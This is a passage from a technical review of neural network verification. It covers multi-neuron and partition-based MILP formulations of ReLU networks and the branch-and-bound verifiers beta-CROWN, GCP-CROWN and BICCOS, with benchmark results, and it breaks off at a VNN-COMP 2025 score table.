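The first layer can output (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Every convex relaxation of the layer must still include (1, 1), where the final value is 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove this point, because they only relate those layers' outputs to their inputs. The best bound is therefore at most 0, however many neurons the method relaxes together within each layer.

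Mao and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large in other networks. The incompleteness extends to relaxations that treat any fixed number of consecutive layers jointly, and to networks with sigmoid or tanh activations.

Multi-neuron relaxations nevertheless have an advantage beyond tighter bounds. Mao and colleagues prove that adding a polynomial number of suitable ReLUs to a network, without changing the function it computes, can make a layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation exact. No such rewriting works in general for the triangle relaxation, because it cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the maximum of two numbers, a result they cite from Baader and colleagues.

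The simplest such network shows the problem. For $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a).$$

The triangle limits the ReLU's output to $(b - a + 1)/2$, so the bound on the maximum is $(a + b + 1)/2$, which reaches 1.5, while the correct value is 1. Relaxing this neuron over both of its inputs adds the inequality $y \le 1 - a$, which lowers the bound to exactly 1. This does not contradict the result of Baader and colleagues, which covers relaxations that relate each output only to its own pre-activation.

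Another way to obtain exact bounds is to split the input region into convex pieces and relax the network on each one. Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations need fewer pieces than single-neuron ones.

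## Formulations between big-M and the convex hull, 2021 to 2023

A solver that branches on neurons can use the big-M model, which is small but weak, or the convex hull of each neuron, which needs copied inputs or exponentially many inequalities. In 2021 researchers at Imperial College London proposed a family of models between the two that let the user choose the balance between size and strength.

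### Splitting a constraint into groups

Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2021), in *Between Steps*, developed the idea for general choices between constraints. Suppose alternative $k$ requires $\sum_i h_i^k(x_i) \le b_k$, where each $h_i^k$ is a convex function of one variable. Balas's formulation would copy every $x_i$ for every alternative. Kronqvist and his co-authors instead divide the variables into $P$ groups $S_1,\dots,S_P$ and give each group's sum a variable of its own:

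$$\sum_{i \in S_s} h_i^k(x_i) \le \alpha_s^k \ \text{ for each group } s,\qquad \alpha_1^k + \dots + \alpha_P^k \le b_k.$$

The first set of constraints can hold whichever alternative the solver picks. Only the last one depends on the choice, so Balas's formulation only has to copy the $\alpha$ variables. Their number depends on $P$ and on the number of alternatives, but not on the number of original variables.

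In *P-split formulations*, Kronqvist, Misener and Tsay (2022) sorted five images of 784 pixels into three clusters. The big-M model ran out of time after 30 minutes, and the convex hull model took 1,101 seconds on average. The P-split model with four pixels per group took 21 seconds, although the solver explored 859 nodes instead of 310. Clustering suits the method unusually well because its constraints are quadratic, and grouping makes the choice between them linear. ReLU constraints are already linear, so a network can gain only from the smaller model.

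### The model for a ReLU

Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, adapted the method to neurons. Divide the inputs into $N$ groups, let $g_n = \sum_{i \in S_n} w_i x_i$ be the contribution of group $n$ to the pre-activation, and suppose that $L_n \le g_n \le U_n$. Balas's formulation, applied to the group sums, gives

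$$g_n = g_n^0 + g_n^1,\qquad \sum_n g_n^0 + b(1-z) \le 0,\qquad y = \sum_n g_n^1 + bz \ge 0,$$

$$L_n(1-z) \le g_n^0 \le U_n(1-z),\qquad L_n z \le g_n^1 \le U_n z,\qquad z \in \{0,1\}.$$

Substituting $g_n^0 = g_n - g_n^1$ leaves $N$ new variables per neuron. For the digit classifier with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, two groups per neuron add at most 700 variables, while copying every input adds 181,800.

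With a single group, $y = g_1^1 + bz$, so $g_1^1 \le U_1 z$ becomes $y \le uz$, and $g_1 - g_1^1 \ge L_1(1-z)$ becomes $y \le v - l(1-z)$. These are the big-M model's upper bounds on $y$. With one group per input, $g_i^1$ is the weight times the copy of input $i$, and the formulation gives the convex hull over the input box.

For any number of groups in between, eliminating the copies leaves

$$y \le bz + \sum_n \min\{U_n z,\; g_n - L_n(1-z)\}.$$

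Choosing one of the two expressions for each group produces $2^N$ inequalities. If the limits come from interval arithmetic, these are the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues in which the subset $I$ contains all of a group or none of it. A grouped model therefore uses only some of their inequalities, chosen before the solve starts. Splitting a group keeps the old inequalities and adds new ones, so the relaxation becomes tighter. If neither of two groupings refines the other, neither relaxation is guaranteed to be tighter, even if one has more groups.

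### A neuron with four inputs

Tsay and colleagues illustrate the choice of groups with the weights 1, 1, 100 and 100 and inputs between 0 and 1. Let the bias be −101, so that the pre-activation ranges from −101 to 101. At $x = (0, 1, 0.6, 0.2)$ it equals −20 and the true output is 0. The relaxations allow the following outputs at this point:

| Groups | Copied sums | Upper inequalities without copies | Largest y allowed |
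|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 2 | 40.5 |
| {1, 2}, {3, 4} | 2 | 4 | 40.4 |
| {1, 3}, {2, 4} | 2 | 4 | 21 |
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 4 | 16 | 20 |

In the third row, for example, the group sums are 60 and 21, and each can be at most 101. The limit is then $-101z + \min(101z, 60) + \min(101z, 21)$, which reaches its maximum of 21 at $z = 21/101$. The single copy in the first row is redundant, since $y$ and $z$ determine it.

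With two groups, the formulation can be almost as tight as the convex hull or barely tighter than big-M, depending on how the inputs are grouped. Separating the two inputs with large weights works well here because they dominate the neuron. At $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, however, the ranking of the groupings reverses. The grouping {1, 2}, {3, 4} allows only the correct output of 0, while {1, 3}, {2, 4} allows an output of 1, as big-M does.

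A neuron with hundreds of inputs usually has more dominant inputs than groups, so they cannot each have their own group. Tsay and colleagues therefore group inputs with similar weights. A limit on the group's sum then restricts all its members about equally, whereas in a mixed group it hardly affects the inputs with small weights. Their equal-size rule sorts the signed weights and cuts the list into blocks of equal length. A second rule sets aside the lowest and highest 5% of the weights and cuts the remaining range into equal intervals.

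They compared these rules with random groups and with groups that deliberately mix large and small weights. On a digit classifier with two layers of 100 neurons, they solved more problems with either rule than with either alternative. The random and mixed groupings got worse as the number of groups grew.

### Limits on the group sums

Interval arithmetic computes the bounds $L_n$ and $U_n$ quickly. LP-based tightening can narrow them but requires two linear programs per group, or $2N$ per neuron. Solving separate programs for the active and inactive cases doubles that number but may give tighter bounds.

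The linear programs also capture relations between inputs in the same group. For example, if $x$ is between −1 and 1, the outputs of $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$ can each reach 1, but a linear program over the pair limits their sum to 1 instead of 2. A grouped model can therefore exclude points that the convex hull over the input box contains.

However, using more groups then no longer guarantees a tighter relaxation. Kronqvist and his co-authors prove that guarantee for independent limits, for which the maximum of two sums added together equals the sum of their separate maxima, and likewise for the minima. Interval limits over a box satisfy this condition, but the pair above violates it. Tsay and colleagues therefore add limits on the neuron's whole weighted sum to every model, for a total of $2N + 2$ linear programs per neuron. If a program has not finished after five seconds, they stop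 it and use the interval limit instead.

### Adversaries and verification

Tsay and colleagues first solved margin problems to optimality for 100 images per dataset, each with a random wrong class. The perturbations had a limited total change ε in the $\ell_1$ norm. All the networks had ordinary training, and Gurobi had an hour per problem. Each cell gives the number solved, with the average time in brackets for problems that all three models solved:

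| Network | ε | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×50 | 5 | 100 (58 s) | 100 (43 s) | 100 (84 s) |
| MNIST, 2×50 | 10 | 97 (432 s) | 98 (270 s) | 98 (398 s) |
| MNIST, 2×100 | 2.5 | 92 (525 s) | 100 (285 s) | 94 (554 s) |
| MNIST, 2×100 | 5 | 38 (1,587 s) | 59 (588 s) | 48 (1,085 s) |
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.25 | 68 (1,100 s) | 86 (619 s) | 87 (840 s) |
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.5 | 2 (2,293 s) | 16 (1,076 s) | 11 (2,161 s) |
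| CIFAR-10, 2×100 | 5 | 62 (1,982 s) | 69 (1,083 s) | 85 (753 s) |
| CIFAR-10, 2×100 | 10 | 23 (2,319 s) | 28 (1,320 s) | 34 (1,318 s) |

CNN1 is a convolutional network with 1,852 neurons for MNIST and 2,476 for CIFAR-10. Only the CNN1 rows here use LP-based tightening. On the CIFAR-10 network at ε = 5, two groups worked best on the easy problems and more groups worked better on harder ones, but performance declined again from about seven groups.

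In the verification tests, the solver stopped once it knew the sign of the margin. Perturbations were limited to ε per pixel, and every model used LP-based tightening. CNN2 has about twice as many neurons as CNN1:

| Network | ε | Big-M | Two groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.05 | 82 (199 s) | 92 (27 s) | 90 (52 s) |
| MNIST, CNN1 | 0.075 | 30 (633 s) | 52 (140 s) | 42 (282 s) |
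| MNIST, CNN2 | 0.075 | 21 (667 s) | 36 (161 s) | 31 (306 s) |
| MNIST, CNN2 | 0.1 | 1 (505 s) | 5 (135 s) | 5 (246 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN1 | 0.007 | 99 (101 s) | 100 (26 s) | 99 (45 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN1 | 0.01 | 98 (119 s) | 100 (26 s) | 100 (45 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN2 | 0.007 | 80 (301 s) | 95 (85 s) | 68 (929 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN2 | 0.01 | 40 (744 s) | 72 (176 s) | 35 (1,041 s) |

The two-group formulation solved the most problems, or tied for the most, in every row, and was roughly four to seven times as fast as big-M on the problems that all three formulations solved. The four-group formulation did worse than big-M on the largest network. The average times in the fourth row come from one problem, the only one big-M solved. Tsay and colleagues also switched off Gurobi's cuts for the grouped models, so the results don't reflect the formulations alone. Switching off the cuts for big-M helped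 on some problems and hurt on others. Tsay and colleagues did not test any dedicated verifier.

Adding the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues to the grouped models brought little benefit. In one test, Tsay and colleagues added the most violated inequality for each neuron before branching. On CNN1 at ε = 0.25, this raised the number of problems big-M solved from 68 to 91, more than any grouped model solved. In every other row of the first table, grouped models solved at least as many problems as big-M. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 5, adding the inequalities reduced the number solved with four groups from 85 to 61.

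Replacing the copied sums with their $2^N$ inequalities left the relaxation equally tight, but the model solved fewer problems. For the MNIST network with two layers of 100 neurons at ε = 5, the model with two groups solved 59 problems with copies and 41 with inequalities. With five groups, it solved 45 and 7. Twenty groups would need more than a million inequalities per neuron, too many for the test machine to generate the model.

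### Fewer nodes or faster nodes

The best number of groups depends on two quantities, the number of nodes in the search tree and the time the solver spends on each. *P-split formulations* reports both for a related task, finding an image of limited total brightness that maximises a network's score for a given digit. The networks have two layers of 75 neurons, the brightness limit is 10, and the averages cover problems that every model solved. Dividing the average number of nodes by the average time gives the approximate throughput:

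| Groups | Nodes | Time | Nodes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (big-M) | 1,355,296 | 176 s | 7,700 |
| 2 | 776,591 | 131 s | 5,900 |
| 4 | 459,512 | 124 s | 3,700 |
| 8 | 358,281 | 172 s | 2,100 |
| 16 | 328,487 | 398 s | 830 |
| 50 | 315,059 | 1,109 s | 280 |

Going from one group to four removes two thirds of the nodes, and the solver processes the rest half as fast, so solving takes 30% less time. Going from four to fifty removes less than a third of the remaining nodes, but the solver processes those left 13 times more slowly. The convex hull model was impractical even for networks with 50 neurons per layer, where the solver took more than five minutes to get past the root of the tree.

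Kronqvist and colleagues suggest that the tree stops shrinking because tight bounds are hard to obtain for the second layer. The relaxation of the network can therefore remain weak even with the convex hull of every neuron. Using more groups makes each neuron's model larger without removing this source of error.

Even two groups may not shorten the solution time on easy problems. *Between Steps* includes three small networks with 2, 10 and 3 inputs, trained to approximate standard test functions. Two groups reduced the time from 36 to 29 seconds on the first, but increased it from 22 to 36 on the second and from 142 to 211 on the third. These tests used interval limits and grouped the inputs by position instead of weight, so they understate what a well-chosen grouping can do. Kronqvist and colleagues also suspect that Gurobi handles linear problems especially efficiently when it recognises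 big-M constraints.

### Software and later use

Modelling packages now offer grouped formulations. OMLT, a Python toolkit that turns trained networks into optimisation models, includes a partition formulation for ReLUs, according to its *Neural Network Formulations*. By default, OMLT sorts the weights and divides them evenly, as in the equal-size rule, but users can supply their own grouping. Pyomo, the modelling language underlying OMLT, implements the general method for choices between constraints. According to Pyomo's *PartitionDisjuncts_Transformation*, using more groups can tighten the relaxation but also make the model larger. gamma-opt's *Formulation of NN with the partition-based approach* describes a Julia version that lets users choose the grouping rule, number of groups and bound-tightening method.

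The method is available but has not become standard. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* reports that it performs better in some applications, but still describes big-M as the most widely used formulation. In 2026, *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* and *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* also described big-M this way. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes big-M's popularity to its simplicity. Big-M requires computing two constants per neuron. The grouped model also requires choosing the number of groups, assigning the inputs to them and bounding every group sum, and the best number of groups varies between networks.

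## Branching and cutting planes in dedicated verifiers, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 there were several complete verifiers for ReLU networks, and they looked quite different. Reluplex repaired violated ReLU constraints inside a modified simplex method. Ehlers's solver used a logic solver to choose neuron states and linear programs to check them. Other groups passed a big-M model to a commercial solver. Rudy Bunel and colleagues recast such methods as forms of branch and bound, which lets a designer replace a verifier's bounding method or its splitting rule without changing the other.

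### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can split the perturbation set itself by cutting the box in half along one input. Each half is again a box, so any bounding method still applies, whatever the activation function. But halving every side of a box with $d$ dimensions produces $2^d$ smaller boxes. That is 32 for the five-input aircraft collision-avoidance networks of the ACAS Xu benchmark, and about $10^{236}$ for a 784-pixel image of a digit.

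A verifier can split on a neuron's state instead of the input, as a solver does when it branches on the big-M model. The number of inputs then matters much less, and the search is finite, whereas input splitting may never finish if the largest margin is exactly zero.

The choice between splitting inputs and splitting neurons depends on the problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) exclude ACAS Xu from their tests in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* because that benchmark requires input splitting. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

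A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 is enough to follow the methods in this section. Let

$$v_1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1,\qquad v_2 = -x_1 + x_2 - 1,\qquad h_j = \max(0, v_j),\qquad f = h_1 + h_2 - 1.2,$$

where $f$ is the margin. Its true maximum is −0.2, at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, so the network is robust. Both pre-activations range from −3 to 1, and the triangle relaxation gives $h_j \le (v_j + 3)/4$. Adding the two limits gives $f \le 0.5x_2 - 0.2$, which can reach 0.3, so the verifier has to branch:

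| Subproblem | Bound on f | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| no split | 0.3 | split neuron 1 |
| neuron 1 inactive | −0.2 | verified |
| neuron 1 active | 0.3 | split neuron 2 |
| both active | −1.2 | verified |
| neuron 1 active, neuron 2 inactive | −0.2 | verified |

The table uses the original bounds on each neuron throughout. Recomputing them after the first split would make the second split unnecessary, because neuron 2 is never active when neuron 1 is active.

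The choice of which neuron to split affects the size of the search tree, as the choice of branching variable does in any integer program. BaBSR, a rule from Bunel's group, scores every unstable neuron with a quick estimate of how much splitting it would improve the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching, uses such scores only to shortlist candidates. It then computes a fast bound for each candidate's subproblems, much like strong branching in integer programming.

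### Why verifiers left the linear program

A general solver bounds each node of the tree with a linear program, and the first dedicated verifiers did the same. Simplex and barrier methods give the exact optimum of the relaxation, but they run on ordinary processors and scale badly to large networks. Bound propagation replaces them with matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor (GPU) can run for many subproblems at once. According to Zhang and colleagues, this can make verification two to three orders of magnitude faster than using an off-the-shelf solver directly.

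Results on the oval20 benchmark suggest how much faster verifiers can examine branches with propagated bounds than with an LP solver. The benchmark has three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties each and a one-hour limit per property. On the Base network, BaBSR with an LP solver examined about 1,000 branches in an average of 2,368 seconds, or roughly 0.4 per second. β-CROWN, which uses propagated bounds, examined about 208,000 in an average of 118 seconds, or roughly 1,800 per second. The two results come from different papers and probably different hardware.

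Propagated bounds can be looser than the LP optimum, so a verifier that relies on them may need more branches. Such a verifier also first needed a way to enforce neuron splits. A split adds the condition $v \ge 0$ or $v \le 0$, which cuts the box at an angle, but ordinary backward propagation can only maximise over the whole box.

### Split constraints as multipliers

Shiqi Wang and colleagues solved this problem in *Beta-CROWN* (2021) by moving the split condition into the objective. Suppose a subproblem requires $v \le 0$. For any $\beta \ge 0$, the term $-\beta v$ is then non-negative at every allowed point, so

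$$\max f \;\le\; \max\,(f - \beta v),$$

where the right-hand side may ignore the condition and range over the whole box. For an active neuron, with $v \ge 0$, the added term is $+\beta v$. The backward pass adds it to the coefficients when it reaches that neuron's layer and then continues as usual.

For example, take a neuron with $v = x_1 + x_2$, both inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose that in the branch where it is inactive the backward pass ends with $f \le x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 0.6$. The largest value over the box is 0.9, at $(1, 1)$. But $v = 2$ there, so the point does not belong to this branch. Subtracting $\beta v$ gives

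$$(1-\beta)x_1 + (0.5-\beta)x_2 - 0.6.$$

At $\beta = 0.5$, the second coefficient is zero and the maximum over the box falls to −0.1, which verifies the branch. The true maximum of the expression subject to $v \le 0$ is also −0.1, reached at $(1, -1)$.

Every non-negative $\beta$ gives a valid bound, so the verifier does not need an exact optimum. It uses a few gradient steps to improve the multipliers $\beta$ and the slopes $\alpha$ of the neurons' lower bounds. Adding branching makes the verifier complete, and stopping it early still gives a strong incomplete verifier.

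### Adding cuts to bound propagation

β-CROWN allows one kind of extra constraint, a sign condition on a single pre-activation. Integer programming solvers rely on cuts that are far more general. Gomory and mixed-integer rounding cuts may combine variables from any layer and usually include the binary variables, which the triangle relaxation has eliminated. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the best network verifiers timed out on some instances that a general solver finished quickly, sometimes without branching at all.

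Their method, GCP-CROWN, keeps the binary variables in the relaxation, with values between 0 and 1, and accepts any linear inequality. The derivation follows theirs, rewritten here for a maximisation problem. Number the inequalities by $r$ and let $j$ run over the neurons of all layers:

$$\sum_j \bigl(H_{rj} v_j + G_{rj} h_j + Q_{rj} z_j\bigr) \le d_r.$$

Each inequality gets a multiplier $\beta_r \ge 0$, and the objective gains $\beta_r$ times the inequality's slack (the right-hand side minus the left). The slack is non-negative at every point that satisfies the inequality, so the maximum of the new objective is still an upper bound. The inequalities now only change the coefficients of $v_j$, $h_j$ and $z_j$ and add the constant $\sum_r \beta_r d_r$ to the objective.

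The backward pass works as before until it reaches an unstable neuron. There the objective contains $a h - q z$, where $a$ is the coefficient that $h$ has collected from later layers and from the cuts, and $q = \sum_r \beta_r Q_{rj}$. If $a$ is positive, the pass needs an upper limit on $h$, and the big-M model has two. Give one of them the weight $\pi$ and the other the weight $a - \pi$:

$$a h \;\le\; \pi\bigl(v - l(1-z)\bigr) + (a-\pi)\,u z.$$

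Subtracting $qz$ and collecting the terms in $z$ gives

$$a h - q z \;\le\; \pi v - \pi l + \bigl[(a-\pi)u + \pi l - q\bigr] z.$$

Since $z$ lies between 0 and 1, the last term is at most the bracket or zero, whichever is larger. GCP-CROWN chooses the weight that makes the bracket zero,

$$\pi = \frac{a u - q}{u - l},$$

and clips it to the range from 0 to $a$. The neuron then contributes $\pi v$, which passes to the previous layer, and a constant. Without clipping the constant is $-\pi l$. If $q$ exceeds $au$, then $\pi = 0$ and the constant is zero. If $q$ is below $al$, then $\pi = a$ and the constant is $-q$.

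If $a$ is negative or zero, the pass uses the lower bound $h \ge \alpha v$, and the constant is the larger of $-q$ and 0. The pass also adds any direct coefficient of $v$ from the cuts. At the input layer, this leaves a linear function over a box, which is easy to maximise.

With no cuts, $q$ is zero and $\pi = au/(u-l)$, the slope of the triangle's upper side, so the method reduces to ordinary bound propagation. β-CROWN is the case where each added inequality is a single split condition. Zhang and colleagues print $q$ with a plus sign in the formula for the weight, but the derivation requires a minus. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) restates the formula with the minus sign.

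In the two-input network, the two neurons can never both have positive pre-activations, since that would require $x_2 > 1 + |x_1|$. We can therefore add $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ without losing any input. The relaxation's optimum has $z_1 = z_2 = 0.75$, which violates the inequality by 0.5. With a multiplier $\beta \le 1$, each neuron has $a = 1$ and $q = \beta$, so $\pi = (1-\beta)/4$ and

$$f \;\le\; \pi(v_1 + v_2) + 6\pi - 1.2 + \beta.$$

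The sum $v_1 + v_2 = 2x_2 - 2$ is at most 0, so the bound is $0.3 - 0.5\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ it equals −0.2, the true maximum, so this single cut makes branching unnecessary.

### Cuts from a conventional solver

GCP-CROWN can use cutting planes but does not generate them. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from CPLEX because Gurobi does not let users export its cuts. They encoded the margin problem for each wrong class as a mixed-integer program and ran CPLEX with branching turned off to generate root cuts, which are valid in every subproblem.

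CPLEX runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. Before each round of branching, the verifier collects whatever new cuts are ready, without waiting for more. If none arrive, it behaves like β-CROWN. Because the cuts improve with time, Zhang and colleagues reversed the usual search order and processed the subproblems closest to being verified first, so that the hard ones would benefit from stronger cuts later.

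On oval20, this combination solved every property:

| Verifier | Base: time | Base: branches | Base: timed out | Wide: time | Wide: timed out | Deep: time | Deep: timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPplanet (integer program) | 2,850 s | – | 68% | 2,418 s | 46% | 2,302 s | 40% |
| BaBSR with LP solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% | 2,871 s | 49% | 2,751 s | 39% |
| Active Set with BaBSR | 382 s | 12,005 | 7% | 166 s | 3% | 190 s | 2% |
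| β-CROWN | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% | 78 s | 2% | 5.7 s | 0% |
| α-CROWN + MIP | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% | 204 s | 0% | 77 s | 0% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s | 2,581 | 0% | 3.0 s | 0% | 3.9 s | 0% |

Active Set is De Palma and colleagues' dual solver for the stronger single-neuron relaxation. α-CROWN + MIP gives Gurobi a big-M model with bounds from optimised bound propagation, and its improvement over MIPplanet suggests how much an integer program gains from good big-M constants. The average times count each timeout as 3,600 seconds. On the Base network, β-CROWN's three unsolved properties therefore account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and it took about ten seconds on each of the others. The cuts helped most on the few hardest properties.

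Two benchmarks from the 2021 competition were harder. The first, oval21, has 30 properties, of which at most 27 hold, and cifar10-resnet has 72:

| Verifier | oval21: verified | oval21: time | cifar10-resnet: verified | cifar10-resnet: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, 2021 version | 11 | 395 s | 58 | 100 s |
| MN-BaB | 10 | 435 s | – | – |
| Venus2 | 17 | 387 s | – | – |
| α-CROWN + MIP | 15 | 301 s | 46 | 125 s |
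| GCP-CROWN | 23 | 145 s | 63 | 53 s |

α,β-CROWN is the tool that contains β-CROWN and, since 2022, GCP-CROWN. It was the overall winner of the 2021 competition, yet on oval21 two methods built on integer programming solvers beat it, α-CROWN + MIP and Venus2. On the residual networks the order was reversed. MN-BaB combines branching with multi-neuron relaxations, which are a restricted form of cut.

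Earlier network verifiers could not have used the kind of cuts that CPLEX produced. For the 39 margin problems in oval21 that bound propagation alone could not settle, it produced 65,647 cuts. All but 346 involved several layers, and every one contained at least one binary variable. Before any branching, the average bound fell short of zero by 2.54, and the cuts reduced that gap by 0.51. They settled only four of the 39 problems on their own, so most of their value came from making later branches easier to close.

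### Cuts from verified subproblems

A conventional solver must process the whole network before it can return a cut, and on large networks it may reach the time limit without returning any. Zhou and colleagues therefore take their cuts from the search tree, in a method called BICCOS (branch-and-bound inferred cuts with constraint strengthening).

Suppose the verifier has proved that the margin is negative whenever the neurons in a set $P$ are active and those in a set $N$ are inactive. No counterexample has this combination of states. At least one of these neurons must therefore be in the opposite state, which means

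$$\sum_{i \in P} (1 - z_i) + \sum_{i \in N} z_i \ge 1,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i \in P} z_i - \sum_{i \in N} z_i \le |P| - 1.$$

BICCOS adds this inequality to all remaining subproblems. In the two-input network, the leaf where both neurons are active gives $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$, the cut that closed the root.

Egon Balas and Robert Jeroslow studied these inequalities in 1972 as canonical cuts on the unit hypercube. Fixing $s$ of the $n$ binary variables selects a face of the hypercube with $2^{n-s}$ corners, and the canonical cut removes exactly those corners. Together with the bounds $0 \le z_i \le 1$, the cut describes the convex hull of the remaining corners, so no inequality in the binary variables alone could exclude the face more tightly.

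BICCOS, however, excludes a face because it contains no counterexample, so its inferred cuts can remove feasible points of the model, which a classical valid inequality must keep. The first leaf of the example tree, where neuron 1 is inactive, has $N = \{1\}$ and an empty $P$, so its cut is $z_1 \ge 1$. This removes the input $(0, 0)$ and every other input for which neuron 1 is strictly inactive. These inputs are feasible, but the network's margin on them is at most −0.2, so none is a counterexample. If the verifier then shows that the remaining inputs also have negative margins, the certificate is complete.

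By symmetry, the case where neuron 2 is inactive gives $z_2 \ge 1$. With both cuts, the relaxation has a maximum of −1.2, which is below the true largest margin of −0.2, so it is no longer an upper bound on the margin. Inferred cuts can establish the sign of the margin, which is all a verifier needs, but not its exact value.

These cuts also require a change to GCP-CROWN, whose formulas are written for unstable neurons with free binary variables. Once the search splits on a neuron, its binary variable becomes a constant. Zhou and colleagues changed the formula for split neurons, which contribute $-q$ if active and nothing if inactive, so that all subproblems can share one list of cuts. Rewriting every cut for each subproblem would take a lot of computation when there are thousands of subproblems.

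### Making the cuts useful

Without modification, an inferred cut is useless in the tree that produced it. Any two leaves of a tree separate at some neuron, which is active on the path to one and inactive on the path to the other, so the second leaf already satisfies the cut from the first. In the example, $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ adds nothing to the branch where $z_1 = 0$.

BICCOS strengthens a cut by dropping splits that were unnecessary for the proof. The fifth subproblem in the example, with neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, gives $z_1 - z_2 \le 0$. If we drop the condition on neuron 1, the bound is still −0.2, so the shorter cut $z_2 \ge 1$ is also justified. Each dropped neuron doubles the number of corners the cut removes. The shorter cut always implies the longer one, because the variables it omits lie between 0 and 1.

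Trying every subset of splits would take too long, so the verifier uses a heuristic. It scores each split by how much it improved the bound on the way down the tree. It keeps the splits whose conditions have positive multipliers, and among the others it drops a fixed percentage with the lowest scores. It then recomputes the bound. If the subproblem is still verified, it stores the shorter cut and repeats the process until the proof fails.

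Pairs of cuts can sometimes be merged. For example, $z_1 + z_2 \le 1$ and $z_1 - z_2 \le 0$ together give $z_1 \le 0$. In integer programming terms, adding the two gives $2z_1 \le 1$, so $z_1 \le 1/2$, which rounds down to $z_1 \le 0$ because $z_1$ is an integer.

β-CROWN gets the same result whichever subproblem it takes first, and tends to search depth-first to use memory efficiently. The order matters in BICCOS, which derives cuts from verified subproblems. It explores the tree level by level, because a subproblem verified near the root depends on few neurons and so gives a cut with few terms.

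A cut that is useless in the tree that produced it may still help in another, so before the main search BICCOS can grow several shallow trees with different first splits and share the cuts among them. It spends most of its effort on the subproblems closest to being verified. After a short time, it keeps all the cuts but discards every tree except the one it has expanded most often.

Verifiers based on logic solvers have long recorded failed combinations of neuron states to avoid repeating a branch. Such a record can be equivalent to an inferred cut, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these solvers cannot efficiently use it as a cut, which can also tighten the bound in subproblems where none of those neurons has been split. Venus, the predecessor of Venus2, has similar constraints between neurons, but it doesn't derive them from verified subproblems or shorten them.

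### What the inferred cuts gained

Zhou and colleagues reran β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN alongside BICCOS. The table gives the percentage of properties each method verified. "Automatic" chooses by problem size whether to use several trees, CPLEX's cuts or both, and the last column is an upper limit, in most rows the share that withstood an attack:

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS, basic | BICCOS, several trees | BICCOS, automatic | Upper limit |
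|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 45.5 | 48.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 49.0 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 42.5 | 47.5 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 48.5 | 53.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 47.5 | 49.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 | 54.5 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv-4 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| oval22 | 66.7 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
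| cifar100-2024 | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.5 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 84.0 |
| tinyimagenet-2024 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 78.5 |

On the last two benchmarks, whose residual networks have at least 17 convolutional layers, CPLEX's cuts brought no gain. The inferred cuts verified six more properties out of 200 than β-CROWN on the first and five more on the second. Zhou and colleagues designed the method for these networks, but the gain is modest. On cifar100, more than a fifth of the properties remain undecided.

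On oval22, which has smaller networks, CPLEX's cuts verified 25 of 30 properties, the inferred cuts verified 22, and the two together verified 26. The inferred cuts complement CPLEX's rather than replace them, because a general solver can combine constraints from several layers in ways that a record of past branches does not capture.

The evidence for growing several trees is weak. Compared with the basic version, it gained half a percentage point on two networks in the table and did worse on oval22 and cifar100. The paper's text reports 54.5% for it on CNN-B-Adv, but the results table lists that figure under the automatic setting and gives 52.5% for several trees alone.

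### Dedicated verifiers in competition

The 2022 competition included a new sample of 30 properties for the networks of oval21. α,β-CROWN, which by then included GCP-CROWN, verified 25 of them, and MN-BaB came second on this benchmark with 19. α,β-CROWN won the competition overall, and won again in 2024 with BICCOS added.

It won again in 2025, as Kaulen and colleagues report. Eight teams entered and one withdrew. The tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and the main track had 16 benchmarks, with at most six hours for each. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, making 1,600 the highest possible total.

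They published two sets of scores because some counterexamples did not survive a change of hardware. Rounding errors altered the network's output slightly, and an input that violated the property on one machine satisfied it on another. The strict scores accept a counterexample only if it works on the organisers' machine. The tolerant ones allow a deviation of $10^{-6}$:

| Tool | Main method | Score, strict | Score, tolerant | Wrong answers, strict | Wrong answers, tolerant |
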